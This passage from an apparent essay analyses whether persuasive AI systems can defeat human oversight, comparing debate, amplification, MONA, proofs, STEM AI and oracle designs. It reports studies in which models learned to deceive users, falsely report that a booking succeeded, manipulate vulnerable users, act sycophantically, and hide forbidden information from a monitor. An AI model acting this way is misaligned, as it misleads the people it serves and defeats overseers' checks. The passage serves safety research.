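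The guarantee can require many checks. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements and breaks one of them. A random check picks the broken requirement 1% of the time, and the organiser does the check correctly 90% of the time, so the bad schedule passes each check with a probability of up to 99.1%. It takes 332 passed checks to bring the risk of accepting it below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would be quicker here. That takes 200 checks and, on the same assumptions, misses the broken requirement at most 1% of the time. More checks also make the organiser more likely to reject a good schedule by mistake.

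Small checks work better when each is far easier than the whole task. In another example, a person checks the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Multiplying them again is an exact test, but Zhang and colleagues assume the person may get it wrong about 6% of the time. That misses their 5% target. Five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time if done correctly, lower the limit on false acceptances to 3.3%. But full multiplication would also meet the target if it were half as demanding as they assume. Nobody has yet measured how reliably people carry out such checks.

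Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one model questioned another, but without the checks their guarantee requires. When the answering model deliberately defended wrong answers to difficult science questions, the questioner rejected 91% to 94% of them. The same pair did much worse on a harder set of questions, with no instruction to deceive. The questioner accepted 32% of wrong first answers and 25% of right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The questioner may have known too little to ask about the right details.

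*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proposes that a program do the checking and that people make only occasional judgements. A single untrusted AI has to prove that it carried out a long computation correctly, including every step that calls for a human judgement. The program checks only a sample of those judgements. This works if a small share of wrong judgements would not change the final result.

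For example, suppose the safety verdict on the grid change rests on 10,000 small judgements and would stay the same if up to 1% of them were wrong. To change the verdict, a system would have to falsify more than 100 of them, and 299 random checks would catch at least one false judgement with 95% probability. If a single wrong judgement could change the verdict, somebody would have to check them all. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tries to reduce the number of human judgements further. Since developers control how the AI runs, they can return it to an earlier point and ask it something different.

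With fewer judgements to make, the engineer could spend longer on each one. But Chen and colleagues treat the human answers as the standard of correctness. Their method can catch a system that misreports what she would say about a detail of the grid change, but not one that has misled her about that detail.

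## Approval-based training, and whether the system must already be misaligned

Debate and amplification limit what a system can do to its overseer, but they don't explain why it would mislead her. Premise 4 of the objection is that something leads the system to send a winning message even when the grid change is unsafe.

Critics can argue that the objection is circular. A system that wants to deceive its overseers has a goal its developers would reject, so it is already misaligned. Developers use oversight to prevent misalignment, so anyone who starts with such a system has assumed that oversight already failed. If the training had worked, the system would not want to mislead anybody, and its skill at persuasion would be no cause for alarm.

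The charge assumes that only a system that wants to mislead will send misleading messages. Such messages could come from goals the system already had, but they could also come from the way training on ratings works, an honest mistake, or an outsider who uses the system to reach the engineer.

### Bad goals from the start

A language model could pick up unwanted goals while it trains on an enormous amount of text, before anyone rates its answers. Later training may not remove them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues warn in *MONA* (2025) that a model with a strong "character" may exploit its rewards in ways that its reinforcement learning did not directly encourage.

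In this case, the objection does assume the bad goals without showing that training would produce them. But the engineer still has to review the system's changes, partly in case the training went wrong, just as a bank's auditors have to catch dishonest managers as well as careless ones.

Suppose 5% of training runs produce a misaligned system, and a competent review would catch four out of five of those. The risk that a run produces a misaligned system that passes review is then 1%. If the system can talk the engineer into anything, her review catches none, and the risk rises to 5%. Persuasion makes the risk five times as large but can't raise it above 5%. So the critic is right to object when somebody argues from a system's persuasive power alone that disaster is nearly certain.

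### Selection without intent

Training on ratings reinforces any kind of note that wins the engineer's approval, so it can produce misleading notes even if nothing in the system aims to mislead.

Wei Dai raised a version of this problem in a discussion of Christiano's proposals. Christiano had hoped that an overseer who could follow an agent's thinking would notice if it was planning to attack her judgement. Dai asked what would happen if the agent had no such plan, but was thinking about something unrelated in a way that happened to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Agents that think this way would get high scores, so training would keep them. Training would therefore select for exploiting the flaw, even though the overseer would find no plot in the agent's thoughts.

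Another researcher replied that the training process is much less intelligent than the model it produces, so the most worrying attacks should come from the model. Training also changes a model gradually, so developers could inspect successive versions, find where an attack began to develop, and retrain from just before that point.

Dai answered that an unintelligent process with far more computing power can still search harder than the model does, and that future training methods may be both fast and intelligent. The other researcher conceded that the plan requires an overseer who isn't too easy to exploit. That is a large concession, because if a flaw makes the engineer feel certain, she is unlikely to notice it in any version. Gradual change gives developers more chances to spot the problem but doesn't prevent it.

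A simple model shows how much error selection can add. Suppose that

rating = quality + error

where the error is how much better an output looks than it is. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest-rated of 1,000 outputs will on average be 3.24 of these standard deviations above the mean, which is a rating of 4.58. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half. The winner is about 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical output, and also about 2.3 standard deviations more misleading.

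The developers have gained something, because the winner is better than about 99% of the outputs. But the engineer thinks it is twice as far above average as it is. If a grid change needs a quality of 3 to be safe, she will wrongly approve this one.

The balance depends on how widely the errors vary compared with quality:

| Standard deviation of error | Gain in quality, best of 1,000 | Gain in error | Share of the gain that is error |
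|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.03 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 9.2 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 32 | 99% |

Quality improves in every row and would improve further if the developers chose from a million outputs. This holds if both quantities follow bell curves, on which extreme values are very rare.

Now suppose errors have a heavy tail, meaning extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve. For example, let the chance of an error larger than x be 1/x³ for any x above 1. Then one output in 1,000 has an error above 10, and one in a million has an error above 100. The best-rated of a million outputs will typically have a rating around 100.

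An output can be rated 100 with ordinary quality and an error of 100, or with a quality of 3 and an error of 97. An error above 97 is only about 10% more likely than one above 100, but only one output in 740 has a quality of 3 or more, so the best-rated output is almost certainly of ordinary quality. On average, the best-rated of 1,000 outputs is about 0.4 standard deviations better than a typical one, but the best-rated of a million is only about 0.04 better.

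Nobody knows whether the errors in real overseers' ratings have a heavy or a light tail. If some messages can overwhelm anyone's judgement, the tail is heavy, and training will favour those messages once the system produces them. If the most misleading notes are only somewhat more convincing than average, training on ratings will keep improving the system, although the engineer will trust it more than she should.

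### Evidence from training on ratings

Wen and colleagues' experiment covered programming as well as questions about a long passage. Ten students each had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. In a pilot, students had usually relied on two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

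After the training, the share of programs that human judges approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely rose. The judges' error rate went from 31.3% to 45.7%. According to Wen and colleagues, the model had learned to write partly wrong programs that passed the judges' tests. Its code had also become harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for.

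They also tried a detector that had picked out deliberately planted bad behaviour in another model almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on their model's misleading answers. That result would be expected if selection had produced those answers without anything like an intention to deceive, although the detector may have failed to transfer between models.

ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, examined the code and found a serious problem with the part of the experiment that used passages. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training software had cut them to fewer than 500. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all.

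Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the experiment with the full text, a newer model and some smaller changes. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that it was gaming the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still found no sign of gaming. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or rerun the other versions. Wen's team told them that the limited information was part of the design.

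The critique greatly weakens the original result as evidence about ordinary training, but it fits the selection model well. A system that can't see the passage can only guess, so its answers vary little in quality, and nearly all the improvement in its ratings has to come from errors in the ratings. When the system can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it, the easiest way to get a higher rating is to be right. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that are too hard for both the system and its judge. A system that knows more than the engineer is a different case, because it could get the change right but she still might not be able to tell.

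Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they consider feedback from ordinary users riskier than feedback from paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied user feedback in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users.

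In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the weather in New York made the trip a bad idea. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to support their harmful habits and rewarded it when it did. The model learned to encourage drug use and violence.

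The model also learned to mislead the users who would reward harmful advice. Even when they made up only 2% of the therapy users, it identified them from hints in their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out bad conversations with another model worked better in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

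These users were artificial, and the researchers had deliberately made some of them gullible. Real vulnerable people might be harder to identify. But the experiment matters for the circularity charge because the model was almost entirely harmless at the start and learned from the ratings to single out users it could mislead. The training therefore produced the kind of system that the critic says the objection assumes.

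In a milder case in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, about a week after releasing it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

OpenAI later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

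Some of OpenAI's testers noticed that the model seemed slightly off. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company released it anyway because users had rated it well in trials. Those trials were a poor check because the training had rewarded the same kind of approval the trials measured. The testers did better because they judged the model's behaviour by other standards.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested how often reward models favour agreement over truth. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the questions.

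They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the chosen one more likely to agree with the mistake when the reward favoured agreement, and less likely when it favoured correction. This helped on most of the questions but did harm on a large minority.

Shapira and colleagues also worked out how far training should shift a model. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake, and agreeing answers score one point higher. With β = 1, the share that agree rises to 73%, and with β = 3 it rises to 95%. If the model starts out giving the correct answer a high probability and agrees with the mistake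 only 1% of the time, the share rises to about 3% with β = 1 and 17% with β = 3.

The heavy-tail problem arises here too. Shapira and colleagues point out that strong training can increase sycophancy even when the reward favours correction on average, if a few answers that agree with the user get extremely high scores.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. This requires a reliable detector of agreement, and they warn that training against an imperfect one could lead the model to exploit its mistakes. They also suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because raters who hold a misconception favour answers that repeat it. If so, developers shouldn't have the engineer who requested a grid change also score the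 note that defends it.

### Honest mistakes and other people's messages

A system with good goals can still persuade the engineer of something false. Suppose it proposes 1,000 changes, believes all of them are safe, and is wrong about 50. If she reviews them with an open mind, she catches 30 of the 50, so 20 unsafe changes get through. If its explanations are so convincing that she stops looking for mistakes, all 50 get through, even though the system never tried to deceive her.

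The circularity charge doesn't apply here, because nothing is wrong with the system's goals. But the threat is much weaker than the one in the objection. The system isn't trying to win approval for unsafe changes, so it has no reason to concentrate its mistakes where she is least likely to notice them. It would probably also cooperate if she asked it to list the points it was least sure of, or to stay silent until she had formed her own view.

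The problem is worse in subjects where nobody can check the answer. If developers improve a system's moral philosophy by having philosophers rate its arguments, they select for arguments that convince philosophers. Developers could offset this by penalising the system whenever it convinces people of something known to be false. But they can apply this penalty only to questions with known answers, and the system might learn to be careful only on those questions.

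An outsider could also mislead the engineer through an honest system. Suppose a contractor who wants the breaker delay removed writes a misleading comment in a fault log. The system reads thousands of logs, finds the comment relevant and quotes it in its note. The engineer reads the contractor's words in a document she trusts because the system wrote it. If the comment also convinces the system, it will repeat the claim in its own words, and she won't know the claim came from the contractor.

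The system can mislead the engineer without being misaligned, just by passing along a false claim it should have questioned. Developers can have it label every quotation with its source, and they can limit what the engineer reads to keep outsiders' text away from her. These measures help less once the system has accepted the false claim and built its own argument on it.

### Approving only what the overseer can foresee

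One reply to the selection problem changes what the engineer rates. In 2014 Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. She rates an action by the consequences she expects from it.

This differs from rewarding results. If the engineer rewards the system whenever her instruments show a quiet week on the grid, it can earn reward by tampering with the instruments. If she instead scores each action in advance by whether she expects it to help, tampering earns nothing unless she approves of it. Christiano also expected mistakes in this set-up to do less damage than mistakes in a system's goals. An apathetic overseer would produce a half-hearted system, whereas a system with slightly wrong goals might conceal the mistake and work against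 its users.

One commenter objected that a thorough enough search over actions would find one whose description brainwashed the overseer into approving it. The reply was that the overseer should be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, although a large enough search would still find some that she misjudges. Christiano's own remedy was to have the overseer also approve each step of the agent's reasoning, since she would presumably never approve a step such as "look for actions she overrates". That deals with an agent that searches for her mistakes, but not with Dai's problem, in which no step looks like an attack.

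MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) turns the idea into a training method. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for its immediate score and for the later scores it makes possible. MONA replaces those later scores with an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be.

For example, suppose the system writes tests for its grid change and then the change itself. Easy tests score 0.9 because they are correct but dull, and the change then scores 1.0. Thorough tests score 1.0, but the change then scores only 0.6. Ordinary training uses the total score, which is 1.9 with easy tests and 1.6 with thorough ones, so the system learns to write easy tests. MONA scores the tests on their own, so the system learns to write thorough ones, which score 1.0 rather than 0.9.

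Farquhar's team ran a similar experiment with a language model, using the same feedback for ordinary training and for MONA. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which its programs passed without solving the problem. With MONA, the model's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of good tests.

In a second experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided whether to approve them using only its summaries. It was not supposed to consider nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. But the researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical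 English applicant's with suspicion, and the monitor didn't flag it. The model trained with MONA didn't hide nationality in its summaries.

These results matter most for slow persuasion, which takes many steps. A system might behave well 200 times to get one bad change approved, or an AI adviser might spend a month turning a politician against a colleague. Under MONA, the system still has to win approval for its last message, but training no longer rewards it for using earlier steps to build trust or otherwise prepare for that message.

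MONA doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the engineer in a single note. Farquhar and colleagues show that the system can still gain by making a rater think an action will turn out well, and they say that MONA can't solve sycophancy. They also warn that this kind of exploitation can become more likely if the system explains its action before the overseer scores it, as it does with the safety note in the grid example.

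The approval must also be a genuine forecast. In one test, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the outcome when a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision. The model being trained soon learned to hide nationality in its summaries again, because the copy responded to the summaries' tone. Developers who use MONA must therefore give up some of their most useful feedback, which is whether the system's plans worked.

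This could make a system much less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained only on what experts expect to work would be unlikely to learn such a move. Farquhar's team therefore don't recommend MONA for current systems. But it may be worth missing a brilliant plan for the power grid if the engineer can't tell it from a disastrous one.

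### Knowing what the system knows

The engineer can't forecast well without enough information, and Christiano called the problem of giving it to her "informed oversight." She needs all the information the system has about whether its proposal is good, but she doesn't need to understand everything about how the system works.

An overseer who is smarter than the system may still be unable to judge its work. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives the example of an agent that solves a sudoku and hands over only part of its solution. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but if there are several solutions, hers may differ from the agent's. She then can't tell whether the agent's part belongs to a complete solution, which the agent knows from having solved the puzzle.

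That case is easy to fix, because the agent can show her the full solution. Arbital's other example is harder. An overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no secret messages, but she can't tell which pictures have them. If she scores all the pictures the same, the agent has no reason to leave the messages out. The agent could prove that a picture contains a message by revealing it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none.

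Safety claims are often of this second kind. The system can show the engineer the line of code that removes a delay, but no single line can prove that there is no dangerous interaction anywhere in several thousand others. If the system knows of such an interaction, she needs a way to get it to tell her.

She could reward the system for explaining itself. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses training an agent to maximise the overseer's rating of its action plus a score for how informative its explanation is. This can fail when a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose a change would be rated 80 with its flaw hidden and 20 with the flaw explained, and a full explanation adds 30 points. The system would then get 80 for hiding the flaw but only 50 for explaining it. A bonus of more than 60 would reverse this, but the system might then choose changes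 that have flaws to explain.

The engineer could also examine the system's reasoning, which might expose a system that has found the flaw and left it out of the note. This is much less useful against errors that come from selection, because the system may have no information that the note is misleading. A sycophantic model, for example, might just be more inclined to write agreeable sentences. The engineer could then have all the system's information and still be wrong, because the error is in her own judgement.

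### Training before the system can persuade

Developers could also try to avoid the problem by training the system early, while it is too weak to fool the engineer. It could then get high ratings only by doing good work, so it would never acquire the aim of misleading her, and it would keep its good habits as it became more capable. Amplification similarly depends on timing, since it strengthens the system and its overseer together.

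There is some evidence that a competent judge pushes a system in the right direction. When Chandna and colleagues gave the model and its judge the full passages, training on ratings made the model more accurate. In Shapira's experiments, selection reduced sycophancy wherever the reward favoured correcting the user.

But early training may not determine what the system aims for. In the first row of the selection table, where errors vary by only 0.1, 1% of the improvement in ratings comes from error. A system that aims for quality and one that aims for high ratings would behave almost identically, so training on the engineer's ratings would barely select between them. If the system later becomes much more persuasive and its errors vary by 3, error accounts for 90% of the available improvement. The two aims then lead to very different notes, so the engineer learns which one she has trained only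 after it has become dangerous.

Good behaviour may also disappear if training on ratings continues. Williams and colleagues used a model that had already been through safety training, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of feedback. Developers would therefore need to know when the system was close to being able to persuade the engineer of falsehoods, and stop using her ratings or give her much better help before it could.

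Gradual progress would make this easier. In the discussion with Dai, the other researcher expected capabilities to grow smoothly enough that a slightly older system, with help, could always oversee the newer one. Dai was less sure, noting that people can sometimes see where a process is heading and jump straight to the end. A training method that did the same might take a system past the safe point between two inspections.

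A system can also become more persuasive without further training. Developers may give it more time to think, a memory of past conversations or access to the engineer's email. They may also have it write 1,000 notes and send her the one that a reward model scores highest. If quality and error vary equally, this step alone makes the note about 2.3 standard deviations more misleading. The system's aims haven't changed, and better aims would give limited protection, because the selection happens after the system writes the notes.

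Each time developers give the system a new ability, they can check for this by having it write notes for 200 changes with known flaws and counting how many the engineer approves. If the number rises from 10 to 30, the notes have probably become more misleading. Developers should use the engineers who will do the real reviews, since Williams's model behaved well with most users and badly with a few. The check should work fairly well for errors that come from selection, because nothing is trying to hide them. But a system that already had bad goals could pass by writing an honest note whenever it recognised a test.

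## What the objection rules out, and whether it argues for limiting capability

Ratings, debate and amplification all end with a person judging something a system wrote. Premise 5 claims that every oversight scheme does. As worded, this is false, because programs and instruments can also reject a grid change, and persuasion can't change a stopwatch's reading. But these exceptions are of limited help, since developers turned to human verdicts for the tasks that programs can't check.

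### Verdicts, proofs and measurements

Ratings, debate and amplification all require someone to be convinced. Ratings depend most heavily on a judgment that a persuasive AI could sway. Debate adds an opponent, and amplification reduces how much each person reads, especially with security amplification.

Interpretability tools examine a network's internal numbers to work out what it is computing. If a tool shows that the system was representing two breakers closing at once while it wrote its note, the engineer learns something the system didn't tell her. But she still has to interpret the finding, and the tool may be wrong. Hubinger doubts that such tools would catch a model that was trying to trick them, and warns that a model trained for approval may learn to obscure its internals if the overseer's score depends on inspecting them. The engineer also loses much of the benefit if another AI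 summarises the findings for her in fluent prose, because that AI might persuade her too.

Machine-checked proofs leave much less room for persuasion. An engineer writes a statement in a formal language, for example that two breakers never close within 50 milliseconds of each other. The AI system supplies a proof, and a program checks every step against fixed rules. Flattery and length don't affect the result. The program rejects a 1,000-step argument with one bad step, even though such an argument might defeat an honest debater.

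The checking program can have flaws. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) warns that a larger AI system might exploit weaknesses in mathematical software to manipulate the person using it. Developers can reduce this risk by running each proof through two checkers written by different people, since the two are unlikely to share a flaw.

A human also has to choose what to prove. If the breakers need a gap of 80 milliseconds, a correct proof about a gap of 50 is useless, and the system might even have talked the engineer into choosing 50. But she can write the statement to be proved before the system proposes anything, spend a month on it, ask engineers at other power companies to review it, and then reuse it. Under approval-based training, she has to judge 200 grid changes separately, each time just after reading a note that defends the change. With a proof requirement,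 she makes one decision about breaker timing without such a note in front of her, but a mistake in the statement affects all 200 changes.

Tests with measurable outcomes work in a similar way. A program can run the change through simulated storms and count the minutes each district spends without power. The system can't influence the count unless it tampers with the simulator. But somebody had to choose the storms and what to count. If the measure is the average outage, a change could improve it by making three small districts wait all night for power.

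| Method | What the judge reads from the system | Who answers it | What a program or instrument can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The whole output and its note | Nobody | Little |
| Debate | Short statements from both sides | An equally able opponent | Little, though the dispute may narrow to one checkable fact |
| Amplification | Small pieces | Other members of the group, indirectly | Little |
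| Interpretability report | Nothing directly, if a tool writes the report | Nobody | What the tool measured, but not what it means |
| Machine-checked proof | Nothing | Not needed | Whatever the statement covers |
| Measured test | Nothing | Not needed | Whatever the test covers |

Proofs and tests suit questions about breaker timing, but they can't settle whether a district with many elderly residents should wait an extra hour so that a factory can keep running. Somebody has to make that judgement, because the grid change in this example alters which districts lose power first. Premise 5 is therefore false for part of the engineer's job and close to true for the rest.

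Having another AI system judge the change instead of the engineer would not avoid the problem. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that people can exploit practically any machine-learning system if they try hard enough. FAR.AI's researchers trained an adversary to exploit the weaknesses of a Go program that played far better than any human. The adversary won 97% of its games against the program, and training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train the program.

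FAR.AI also rated oversight schemes by a system's ability and incentive to exploit an AI judge. It rated the risk as high for training on a learned reward model and for scalable oversight, including debate, medium for a form of amplification based on imitation, and low to medium for auditing tools. The risk is lower for auditing tools partly because developers don't train the system on the audit's result. That advantage shrinks if developers keep adjusting the training until a model passes.

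These ratings are subjective and concern AI judges, not people. Rating debate the same as ordinary reward models also seems harsh, since in several trials an opponent helped human judges. But it makes sense to ask whether an AI has an incentive to persuade its overseers, as well as whether it can. It has less to gain from persuading an engineer whose verdicts never feed back into training.

### Comparing schemes

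In its unbounded form, the persuasion objection doesn't help developers choose between these methods. If a system can get any verdict from anyone who reads a sentence it wrote, then one tired engineer reading a long note from it is no worse a safeguard than five rested engineers with a critic to help them and a limit on the note's length.

The bounded form of the objection, which holds that persuasive power is large but limited, does allow comparisons between oversight schemes. A scheme is safer when the judge reads less of the system's writing, when someone capable responds to it, and when more of it can be checked. Experiments give some support to each of these. Limiting an AI's messages eliminated its lead over coached debaters, and a critic helped some weak AI judges, mainly those that checked its criticisms.

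The three considerations sometimes conflict. Showing judges less text can hide the context that would expose a false claim, as happened in Ought's trial with film reviews. A debate puts more AI-written text in front of the engineer than a single note does, but half of it comes from an opponent. She may be better off with the debate if she can check the point that decides it, and with the short note if she can't. So even the bounded form gives only a partial ranking, and developers would have to test the close cases.

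### Whether the objection proves too much

An argument is suspect if it would also refute something that plainly works. A health minister who has to approve a vaccination programme may know far less about immunology than her chief scientific adviser. If a big enough gap in ability made human review worthless, her approval would be worthless too, and so would a patient's consent to surgery.

Ministers who review expert advice do catch some mistakes, and they don't have to win an argument with the expert to do it. A minister can consult a rival immunologist, check how the adviser's earlier forecasts turned out, or start with a pilot in one town. The adviser also knows that a serious deception could end a career. If an engineer's review of an AI system were worthless just because the system knows far more than she does, the minister's review would be worthless too.

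A defender can answer that persuasive ability matters here, not knowledge. No scientific adviser can talk every minister into everything, so the unbounded form of the objection doesn't apply to ministers. If so, the comparison doesn't count against the objection, but the defender still needs evidence that AI systems will become able to talk every overseer into anything. So far they are a few points more persuasive than the best humans in written conversation.

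The minister's protections may also be weaker against an AI. The rival expert might be another copy of the same model. An AI may build a good record as part of a plan, and concern for its career may not restrain it. The comparison shows that people can usefully review some advisers who know more than they do, but not that they can usefully review any such adviser.

The unbounded form of the objection also implies that overseers' rejections are as worthless as their approvals, since the system could get any decision from anyone who read its words. The same is true of a decision to switch the system off or restrict it to safer tasks, if the people deciding have read what it wrote. Nearly every way of using the system would then be unsafe, including most of the precautions that people who accept the objection might suggest.

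A defender of the objection can accept all this. Thermodynamics counts against every design for a perpetual motion machine, and people conclude that they shouldn't try to build one, not that thermodynamics is flawed. Likewise, if no overseer could safely review a system's work, developers shouldn't build a system whose work needs reviewing. On this view, the objection is a bad guide to choosing an oversight scheme because it is about which systems to build.

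The logic is fine, and a sweeping conclusion doesn't make an argument wrong. But thermodynamics rests on an enormous number of measurements, while nobody has observed an unbounded persuader.

But the defender doesn't need to be certain that such a system is coming. In the earlier example, where 5% of training runs produced a misaligned system, the risk was 1% with a competent review and 5% with a useless one. Suppose the developers see a one in ten chance that their next system could defeat the review completely. The risk becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5%, or 1.4%. If they think the chance is one in two, it becomes 3%. They can find that worth avoiding without knowing whether persuasion has a ceiling. How much delay or lost usefulness they should accept to avoid it depends on how much harm the system could do if it passed the review, and a system that controls a power grid could do much more than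 a spelling checker.

### Systems that know little about people

One way to limit persuasion is to build systems that know very little about the people they would have to persuade. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for this in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine using an advanced AI to design a city's mass transit system. The designs look good and come with sensible arguments and figures, and the city must decide whether to build one.

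Kumar and Garrabrant say that whether a design that looks good is good depends on whether the system was modelling humans. If it knew about transport but not about people, the design probably is good, because the system couldn't have aimed at people's approval. If it did model people, the design may be partly fitted to what they approve of. They compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying old papers instead of the subject. The higher the score, the less we can infer from it about what the student knows. In their terms, human modelling makes the audit less independent of what it audits.

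An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of a system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Half of the approved designs are then good. Now suppose a system that models people also produces 10% good designs, but gets reviewers to approve 95% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. Only about 15% of its approved designs are then good.

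But a system that understands passengers should also design better transit. If 40% of its designs were good, about 51% of the approved ones would be, so approval would be about as reliable a sign of a good design as before. Knowledge of people improves the designs but makes the review less accurate, and nobody can say in general which effect is larger.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming mistakes. They think a system with an accurate model of people is only a small change away from one that uses the model to manipulate them. A bug in a system that knows only about puzzles is less likely to lead to manipulation.

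They accept that an AI's ignorance about people doesn't remove the problem entirely. If reviewers reject a strange design and the developers then adjust the system until its designs pass, the process selects for designs that fool reviewers. They expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts between versions of the system, not within each one.

STEM AI, a proposal that Hubinger analyses, takes the idea further. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools to make sure it wasn't thinking about anything else. The model could still be very valuable, and Hubinger mentions protein folding and cures for major illnesses as examples. But even if it thinks only about the problems it is given, it might create other models that think about other things.

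The engineer could use such a system for breaker timing but not to decide which districts should lose power first, because a system with no information about people can't take into account that a hospital matters more than a car park. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty, noting that a transit system is for humans, so the task can't be specified fully without information about them, and that even puzzles reveal something about their designers.

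The proposal also conflicts with most of the schemes that might supervise the system. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that the usual forms of debate and amplification both involve modelling humans. A system trained on the engineer's judgements learns about the engineer. It learns even more if she scores its reasoning as well as its results, but if she doesn't, she may miss a system that is reasoning towards something dangerous. Developers could replace her judgements with an automatic score, but only for tasks where they can write one.

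Hubinger's most serious criticism of STEM AI is that it can't help with alignment research, because that research requires thinking about humans. It might give people powerful new technology, including better ways to build AI, without making the next AI any safer.

The biggest practical obstacle is that developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and a model can't be trained on millions of arguments without learning something about what convinces people. Withholding information about one particular engineer is much easier, but would probably achieve little, since personal details barely made the models that Hackenburg's team tested more persuasive.

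Kumar and Garrabrant say that developers should decide early whether to model humans at all, because they should either do it very well or avoid it completely, depending on whether it is a good idea. Developers of general-purpose systems have already chosen to model humans. Avoiding human models remains practical for specialised scientific systems, which could do some of the work that developers would otherwise give to a system that knows how to persuade.

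### Narrow answers

Developers could restrict what the system can say to people without limiting what it knows about them. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examine oracles, which are AI systems that act in the world only by answering questions. They conclude that even this approach presents considerable challenges. Sealing the computer perfectly would not stop it from giving persuasive answers.

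In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would get the oracle released, the oracle knows which one, and it prefers release to everything else. They then look for designs that would still be safe.

A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people have checked beforehand, and the answer that would free it isn't on the list. For the grid change, the list might be "install", "reject" and "run more simulations". A system that can give only one of these answers can't flatter the engineer, invent a storm or tell her that everyone else has signed.

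The list has to stay short, and combining lists is risky. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, which allows 32 answers, but a question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each half is safe on its own, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can verify and reward the first answer before asking for the second. They would also reward an oracle only for its current answer, because otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many harmless ones.

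Somebody also has to check whether the answer was right. For questions with no obvious standard, such as which research project to fund, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice alongside one picked at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice did. Grid operators could similarly test the oracle's change in one small district and a random change in another, if they accepted the risk of a blackout in both.

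The main weakness is that a one-word answer can still be false. "Install" contains no argument, so the engineer can only go by the oracle's record, and if it has been right 200 times, that may be enough to convince her. Restricting the answer blocks charm and rhetoric but doesn't reduce the trust the oracle has earned. It also removes the explanation that might have helped her find a mistake.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, allows long answers. It is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Suppose the engineer asks it to forecast next week's peak demand. One time in 100, at random, the system hides the forecast from everyone, and a program waits a week and scores it against the true figure. The other 99 times, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then does she read the forecast. In symbols, the reward is

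R = I × S(F, o)

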